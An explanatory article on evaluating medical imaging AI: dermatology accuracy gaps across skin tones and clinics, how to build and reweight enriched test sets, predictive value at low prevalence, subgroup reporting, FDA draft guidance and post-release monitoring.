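The gap between skin tones also persists in the field. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested a general-purpose model from 2024 on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. Its sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were significantly lower on skin types III to VI than on types I and II. A meta-analysis of six studies, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found an average AUC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

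### A drop at 22 clinics

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model ranks 419 skin conditions, and the researchers counted it as right if the reference diagnosis was among its top three. It was right on 82.6% of test cases from the sources that supplied its training data. At the new clinics, it was right on 73.6% of cases photographed by clinicians and 70.7% of those photographed by patients.

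The model's overall scores on the two kinds of photograph did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers conclude that it handled both about equally well. But the patients' photographs seem to have shown easier cases, since dermatologists scored 87% on them and 79% on the clinicians' photographs. On the clearest cases, those on which three reference dermatologists agreed, the model scored 82% with clinicians' photographs and 72% with patients' own.

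Much of the drop in accuracy at the new clinics came from a different mix of diseases, with more infections than in the training data. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the original mix, accuracy rose to 83.6% and 79.1%. Resampling the original test set to match the new clinics' mix had a smaller effect, lowering its score from 82.6% to 78.9%, so the disease mix may explain less than half of the drop.

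The researchers also tried to adapt the model, using about a fifth of the new cases for this and the rest for testing.

| Change to the model | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Adjust its scores to the local disease mix | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain with a random sample of local cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with local cases chosen to favour unfamiliar diseases | 83.7% | 80.2% |
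| Retrain only the last layer on such cases and adjust the scores | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Local cases of unfamiliar diseases helped more than a random sample of local cases, especially with clinicians' photographs. Most of the intervals in the table extend about 5 points or more each way, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Other recent tests have gone better, including three that Pham and colleagues describe. In the PROVE-AI study, researchers set an algorithm's threshold in advance to find 95% of melanomas. The algorithm found 96.8% of the 95 melanomas in the study, with a specificity of 37.4%. At eight German university hospitals with four camera setups, another algorithm had higher sensitivity than dermatologists but lower specificity. At 36 Swedish primary care centres, a third algorithm discriminated well in routine use. But Pham and colleagues give only pooled results for the German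 and Swedish tests, and an algorithm that did well on average over 36 centres could still have done poorly at a few of them.

### Why varied demographics are not enough

Rikhye and colleagues found no association between the model's errors and a patient's age, sex or skin type. Only 63 of their cases had a recorded skin type of V or VI, so they could easily have missed a problem on dark skin. They did find a clear association between errors and disease category. A developer who balanced the test set by age, sex and skin type would not have balanced it by disease category, the feature that mattered most.

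The researchers pooled data from the 22 clinics because the patients were similar in age, ethnicity, type of condition and difficulty of diagnosis. This check is reasonable, but clinics with similar patients can still use different phones, lighting and rules for deciding which cases to photograph. Camera information was available for only about 10% of the data.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to compare the effects of skin tone and disease directly. They trained simple classifiers on features from four existing image models. On DDI, balanced accuracy differed by 10 to 18 points between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The worst group was the lightest skin for one model and the darkest for another. Changing the diseases had a larger effect. With features from a model trained on skin cancers, balanced accuracy was 62% on familiar diagnoses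 but only 21% on a collection of mostly rashes, infections and other non-tumour conditions, where random guessing among the seven categories would give 14%.

This does not show that skin tone is unimportant. The test had 55 to 77 images per skin-tone group, so chance would typically produce a gap of about 10 points. The classifiers had also trained on DDI images of every skin tone, the remedy that closed the gap in 2022. The comparison is also between a two-class task and a seven-class one. The safer conclusion is that a model can fail on unfamiliar diseases even when the test includes every skin tone.

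Recorded demographics help only to the extent that they correlate with the features that cause errors. A hospital can recruit men and women of every age and skin tone and still photograph all of them with the same camera. DDI includes a range of skin tones, but all its images come from one health system, and most were taken with a clinic smartphone held about six inches from the lesion. For the same reason, a hospital in another country may add less variety than expected if it uses the same scanner and sends the same kinds of patient for imaging.

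### One broad test or a test at every hospital

Some researchers and developers would argue that a model that has done well at many varied hospitals is ready for general use. Rikhye and colleagues suggest that differences in photographers and devices may matter less if the training data are diverse enough. A second, practical argument is that a hospital that sees 20 cases of a cancer in a year cannot measure the model's sensitivity precisely. Even if the true sensitivity were 80% everywhere, the model would find 12 or fewer of the 20 cancers at about three in a hundred such hospitals, and those hospitals might reject a good model.

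The case for local testing is that a new hospital can differ from the others, however many of them have tested the model. MIT's article presents the findings of Salaudeen and colleagues as a reason to ask whether every new setting needs its own test. The results from the Bay Area clinics also support local testing, because adapting the model to them raised its accuracy by 13 to 15 points, and nobody would have known it needed adapting without testing it there. Drukker and colleagues warn that a model can also deteriorate as a hospital's equipment, treatments and patients change, and they recommend regular checks after it enters use.

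The disagreement depends largely on how much performance varies between hospitals. Suppose a model has an average sensitivity of 80% in a broad test, then detects 12 of 20 cancers, or 60%, at one hospital. The best estimate for that hospital combines the two results, giving more weight to the local one when hospitals differ more. If the true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 7 points, the estimate is about 72%. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the estimate stays very close to 80% because the local result is mostly noise.

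A developer can estimate this variation only by testing at many hospitals and comparing the results. If it is small, one broad test can support general use, with occasional checks for changes over time. Each hospital has good reason to run its own test before relying on a model whose variation is large or unknown, as it is for most current models. The HAM 10000 algorithm, for example, classified most lesions in DDI as benign at the threshold chosen on its original data, and a hospital could have discovered this by running the algorithm on ten known cancers.

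## How to build and report a test that covers rare cases

A hospital that wants more than a quick check on ten known cancers needs a test planned around the rare cases. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, give detailed advice on planning one. They were a committee of pathologists, researchers and AI developers, and they expect much of the advice to suit other medical images too. Combined with the sample-size calculations described earlier, it leads to this order of work:

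1. Define the target population: which patients, which diagnostic task and which kinds of image the model is for.
2. Ask clinicians to list the classes and covariates that might matter.
3. Set a minimum number of cases for each class and subgroup on the list.
4. Collect every patient who fits the definition over a fixed period.
5. Count the cases, and add rare ones deliberately until each group reaches its minimum.

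### Deciding what the test must cover

Homeyer and colleagues recommend defining the target population before collecting the data, because developers who define it afterward may be tempted to fit the definition to the cases they have. They also suggest giving examples of images inside and outside the definition, so that the people who later sort the images do so consistently.

Clinicians and laboratory staff know of covariates that a programmer would probably miss. For a microscope slide, the committee's list includes disease stage, tissue thickness, air bubbles, surgical ink and pen marks. A model could easily learn to use pen marks as a shortcut if pathologists mark tumours more often than healthy tissue.

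Each subgroup needs a minimum number of patients with the disease as well as a minimum total. Peeters, Rommes and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, tested a commercial program that looks for two eye diseases in photographs of the retina. They calculated that each subgroup needed 541 patients, 338 with the disease and 203 without, to have a 90% chance of showing that the program exceeded a minimum performance by a set margin. One of the diseases, diabetic macular oedema, had a prevalence of 11.8% in their data. At that prevalence, 541 consecutive patients would include about 64 with the disease, and finding 338 would take about 2,900 patients.

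### Consecutive patients first, added cases second

Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting all the cases that arise over a period such as a year, at laboratories in several countries. The developer should collect them at the point in the daily work where the model would be used. Collecting new cases under a written protocol is safer than using an archive, because whoever assembled the archive had another purpose and may have left patients out.

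A consecutive sample shows how common each class is, and it includes awkward cases that nobody would have picked. Developers can remove images that fall outside the intended use, but not artefacts or odd-looking cases that the model will have to handle. Peeters and colleagues left out patients with cataracts, laser scars or blocked blood vessels in the eye, and photographs that the program's quality check rejected. These exclusions are reasonable if clinics won't use the program on such cases, but the reported scores don't apply to them.

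The consecutive sample will usually contain too few rare cases, so the developer searches archives or asks other hospitals for more. Each hospital that supplies rare cases should also supply ordinary ones, because otherwise the model could score well by recognising which hospital a case came from. The developer should mark the added cases in the data so that others can calculate results with and without them.

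### Reweighting an enriched test set

A test set that deliberately contains more rare cases than natural prevalence would give is an enriched test set. Its raw accuracy applies to a mix of patients that no clinic sees. To estimate accuracy in the target population, the developer measures each class separately and then weights the classes by their natural prevalence:

$$\hat A_w=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{c_k}{n_k} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat A_w)=\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Se}_k(1-\mathrm{Se}_k)}{n_k}$$

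Here $w_k$ is the natural prevalence of class $k$, $n_k$ is its number of test cases, $c_k$ is the number the model gets right, and $\mathrm{Se}_k$ is the true sensitivity. The variance formula follows from the standard error of a proportion, and the variances add because the classes are separate samples.

Suppose a skin model finds 320 of 400 cancers and correctly clears 380 of 400 images without cancer. Its raw accuracy is 87.5%. If the cancer's natural prevalence is 1%, the reweighted accuracy is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 95%, or 94.9%. The table compares this test with one on 800 consecutive patients.

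| | 400 cancers and 400 others | 800 consecutive patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the test | 400 | 8 on average |
| Standard error of sensitivity | 2.0 points | about 14 points |
| Standard error of specificity | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard error of accuracy at natural prevalence | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

Enrichment makes the sensitivity estimate about seven times as precise, at a small cost to the other two.

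If the weights are estimated from a consecutive sample of $N$ patients, their sampling error adds roughly $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k(\mathrm{Se}_k-A)^2$ to the variance, where $A$ is the accuracy at natural prevalence. With 2,000 patients, this is negligible in this example.

Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancers in the test but assumes that they resemble those in the target population. If they came from a specialist archive full of obvious tumours, the sensitivity of 80% is too high, and reweighting the class as a whole will not lower it.

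A developer who has recorded the relevant feature can also reweight cases within the class. Suppose that 25% of cancers in the target population lack dark pigment, but only 5 of 100 test cancers do. To match the population, each of those 5 must count as 5 cases, and each of the other 95 as about 0.8. If the model is equally good at both kinds, the 100 cancers give only as much precision as about 54 equally weighted ones, because 5 of them carry a quarter of the weight. Reweighting can't help if the test set has no cancers without dark pigment, and the developer can't calculate the weights if nobody recorded pigment.

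### Why a positive result can mean so little

Doctors who receive a positive result want to know how likely it is to be right. This share is the positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision. For a prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $\mathrm{Se}$ and specificity $\mathrm{Sp}$, it is:

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{Se}}{\pi\,\mathrm{Se}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{Sp})}$$

If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its positive results are correct 90% of the time when half the patients have the disease, but about 8% of the time when the prevalence is 1%. At that prevalence, 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the model finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so 90 of its 1,080 positive results are correct.

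In the enriched skin test, 320 of the 340 positive results (94%) are correct. At the natural prevalence of 1%, only about 14% of the same model's positive results would be correct. Reporting the 94% without the prevalence would badly mislead a clinic.

The same effect appears in real data from the eye-screening program. The program detected diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina's blood vessels, with a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 94.6%. For macular oedema, the figures were almost identical, at 90.8% and 94.5%, but the predictive value was 68.6%, compared with 94.1% for retinopathy. Peeters and colleagues think lower prevalence is the likely explanation. The formula supports this, since a test with retinopathy's sensitivity and specificity would have a predictive value of 69% at oedema's prevalence of 11.8%.

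For a rare disease, positive predictive value depends mostly on specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% improves the predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% improves it to 48%. An enriched test therefore still needs many patients without the disease.

Estimating predictive value also requires a good estimate of prevalence, which matters more here than for accuracy. If the 1% prevalence came from finding 20 cancers among 2,000 patients, its Wilson interval runs from about 0.65% to 1.5%. Over that range, the skin model's predictive value rises from about 9% to 20%.

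### A comparison that reversed at natural prevalence

Class-balanced test sets, which have the same number of cases in every class, are a common form of enrichment. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, show how far results on such sets can differ from those at the original class mix. They asked MedGemma, a medical model that takes images and text, to sort small patches of bowel tissue into nine types, such as mucus, muscle and cancer, and varied only the form of answer.

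One measure averaged the model's accuracy as it answered a growing share of the patches, starting with those it was most confident about. When the researchers asked the model for probabilities for all nine tissue types, this measure was 0.18 on 1,800 class-balanced patches and 0.32 on 4,921 other patches from the same centre. The balanced sample overrepresented the tissue types on which this request worked badly.

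In Sinhal and colleagues' study, the accuracy figures suggest that the balanced sample exaggerated the failure, although the researchers write that it understated it. Asking for nine probabilities instead of a ranked top three lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points on the balanced validation patches and by 17 points on the full validation set.

On the balanced patches, asking for a ranked top three gave an accuracy about 5 points higher than asking for one answer with a confidence score, but on the full validation set it was 2.6 points lower. The researchers had proposed this advantage as a secondary headline result but withdrew it. At the second centre, the top three was still ahead by about 7 points.

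The ranking of two models can reverse when the mix of classes changes. Suppose model A is right on 60% of a rare class and 80% of a common one, and model B on 40% and 85%. On a balanced test, A scores 70% and B scores 62.5%. If the rare class is 10% of patients, A scores 78% and B scores 80.5%. The second pair of scores can be calculated by reweighting the balanced results, without any new cases. Both rankings are valid, and a hospital might sensibly prefer A if the rare class is a dangerous cancer.

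The "natural prevalence" in the bowel study is the mix of patches in a published collection, which may differ from the mix in a hospital's slides. The collection also has no patient identifiers, so the reported intervals can't account for similarity between patches from the same patient.

### Synthetic cases

For some diseases, no hospital can supply more cases. A developer might then generate artificial images, but Homeyer and colleagues say these cannot replace real ones in a test set. The programs that make them rely on simplified models of how real images vary, so the artificial images are likely to bias the test.

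Suppose a developer makes 100 altered copies of each of 4 cancers. A confidence interval calculated from 400 cases would look precise, but the model will usually be right or wrong about all the copies of a cancer together. With a correlation of 0.9 between copies, the earlier formula for effective sample size gives 4.4 independent cases. A program that generates entirely new images avoids exact copying, but the developer has to assume that the program captures how the disease varies from patient to patient, and it probably doesn't if it learned from those same 4 cancers.

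Artificial images can still be used to study narrower questions, such as whether a model relies on shortcuts, which *RoentMod* tests with edited X-rays. They can also help in training, as Carrión and Norouzi found by testing their model on real photographs. *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for AI studies of heart imaging, also gives simulation a supporting role, with trials on virtual patients before or alongside real use.

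### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

Another option is a statistical model that combines a small subgroup's own result with the results for other subgroups. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. In its simplest form, the estimate for subgroup $j$ is:

$$\hat\theta_j=B_j\,\hat p_j+(1-B_j)\,\mu \qquad\qquad B_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\hat p_j$ is the subgroup's measured sensitivity, $\sigma_j$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the average over all subgroups, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their true sensitivities. A small subgroup has a large $\sigma_j$, so its estimate stays close to $\mu$.

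Suppose the average sensitivity is 80%, $\tau$ is 7 points, and the model finds 2 of 4 cancers without pigment. The standard error with 4 cases is about 20 points, so $B_j$ is 0.11 and the estimate is 77%. Its 95% interval runs from about 64% to 90%, while the Wilson interval for 2 of 4 runs from 15% to 85%.

The extra precision comes from assuming exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the developer has no reason to expect this subgroup to differ from the others in a particular direction. Doctors do have such a reason for cancers without pigment, since the best algorithms in the 2019 skin competition did much worse on melanomas without pigment. If the skin model's true sensitivity for these cancers were 40%, the formula's estimate would still average about 76%, and if the test set contained no such cases, the estimate would always be 80%.

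The method makes more sense for groups such as clinics with the same camera and similar patients, where large differences are unlikely. Even then, the developer should report the raw count next to the estimate, so that readers can see how much of the estimate came from patients in that group.

### What guidelines ask for

In their recommendations for pathology, Homeyer and colleagues call for separate results on every relevant subgroup, with enough cases in each for a statistically meaningful result. They also suggest clustering the images to look for hidden stratification that the recorded covariates miss. To check for shortcuts, they describe removing the informative part of each image, such as the tumour, and training a simple model on what remains. If that model does better than chance, something else in the images predicts the answer, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

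For *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), Reinke, Li and colleagues consulted 92 experts about how to test software that analyses videos of operations. Thousands of frames may come from one operation, and treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Averaging over all frames can also hide poor performance in the most difficult phases of surgery. Developers could easily record which operation and phase each frame comes from, yet a review of published papers found that these mistakes are widespread.

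Three other documents apply to research papers. TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for prediction models, STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. Bissoto and colleagues cite TRIPOD+AI for its emphasis on detailed subgroup analysis and PROBAST+AI for its systematic assessment of bias, but they object that current frameworks depend on developers identifying and labelling the sources of bias. Their chest X-ray collection had more than 80 labelled factors, and some of its weak subgroups still matched none of them.

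Following a reporting guideline doesn't make a test set large enough. A paper with only 4 cancers in its test set can follow a guideline closely, as long as it reports that number. Reporting the number is still useful, because readers can then calculate the confidence interval.

### The status of the FDA's guidance

The main US document is FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends that manufacturers test on data from sites not used for training and plan subgroup analyses in advance. The suggested subgroups include age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and imaging equipment. MedTech Dive quotes the draft's advice that the test data should represent the intended patients.

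All the subgroups on that list depend on recorded features. Testing at the requested new sites also covers features nobody has recorded, because each hospital has its own practices and equipment. The developer may see a drop in performance without knowing the cause.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put its completion on the second-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA describes the draft's recommendations as nonbinding, so a manufacturer could justify a different approach.

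### What device makers publish

Public documents for approved devices often leave out basic facts about the test patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices from 1995 to 2023, which found that 3.6% reported race or ethnicity and 77.9% of the public summaries had no demographic data. Bissoto and colleagues cite the same review for the finding that under 19% reported age subgroups. The share that reported how well the device worked for each group may be even lower, since that is harder to report than patients' race.

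Reporting is somewhat better for more recent devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth of the summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

The numbers depend on which devices and documents researchers count. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no demographic information for 95.5% of devices, compared with 77.9% in the earlier review. It also warns that public summaries may omit information that the manufacturer gave the FDA. Manufacturers may therefore have tested these subgroups, but a hospital choosing a device can't see any results.

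Publishing subgroup results lets readers check the conclusions. Peeters and colleagues conclude that their program showed no significant deterioration in any subgroup. But its sensitivity for retinopathy was 82.5% in people over 65, compared with 90.7% overall, so it missed nearly twice the share of cases in that group, which would matter to a clinic with mostly older patients. The AUC stayed above 94% in every subgroup, which suggests that a different threshold might reduce the problem.

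A useful report includes a table that gives the number of cases, the number the model got right and the confidence interval for each class and subgroup. The table should include diseases with no test cases, with a count of zero. The report should also explain where the added cases came from, what weights the developer used and which patients they excluded.

### What monitoring after release can catch

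A test set describes the patients and equipment of one period, and Kagiyama and colleagues point out that doctors may also revise the definition of a disease. They recommend setting thresholds for action before release. When performance falls below a threshold, the developer should look for the cause, correct the model and repeat all the original tests.

Monitoring can also find problems too rare for any practical test. A random test of 5,000 patients will probably include nobody with a disease that affects one patient in 10,000, but if hospitals use the model on a million patients, about 100 of them will have it.

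Real use also shows what happens when people work with the software. Reinke and colleagues cite a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was accurate on past images but had problems in clinics because of imaging conditions and the pace of work. They also cite a randomised trial of polyp-detection software in which doctors found no more precancerous growths with the software than without it, although earlier tests had shown better detection.

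A hospital can monitor sensitivity only if it learns about the cases the model missed. The earlier model finds 90 of 100 cancers among 10,000 patients. If doctors biopsy only the patients it flags, and 3 of the 10 missed cancers are diagnosed later, its sensitivity will appear to be 90 out of 93, or 97%, instead of 90%. The hospital could also examine a random sample of the 8,920 patients with negative results, but it would have to check nearly 900 of them, on average, to find one missed cancer.

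An overall threshold can also miss a failing subgroup, for the same reason that overall accuracy can in a test. Hospitals would need to monitor known subgroups separately and pool results with each other for the rarest ones.

When monitoring finds a problem, a manufacturer may be able to update the model without a new application if it has a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out in advance what the manufacturer may change and how it will test the result. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives final guidance on these plans. Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 reported having one.

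Regulators may soon rely more on monitoring after release. The FDA published a discussion paper (August 2026) on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or images). Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. For a disease with three known test cases, there may be no other way to learn how well a model works. But the first patients with that disease would then serve as the missing test cases, and the model's mistakes could harm them before anyone noticed a pattern.
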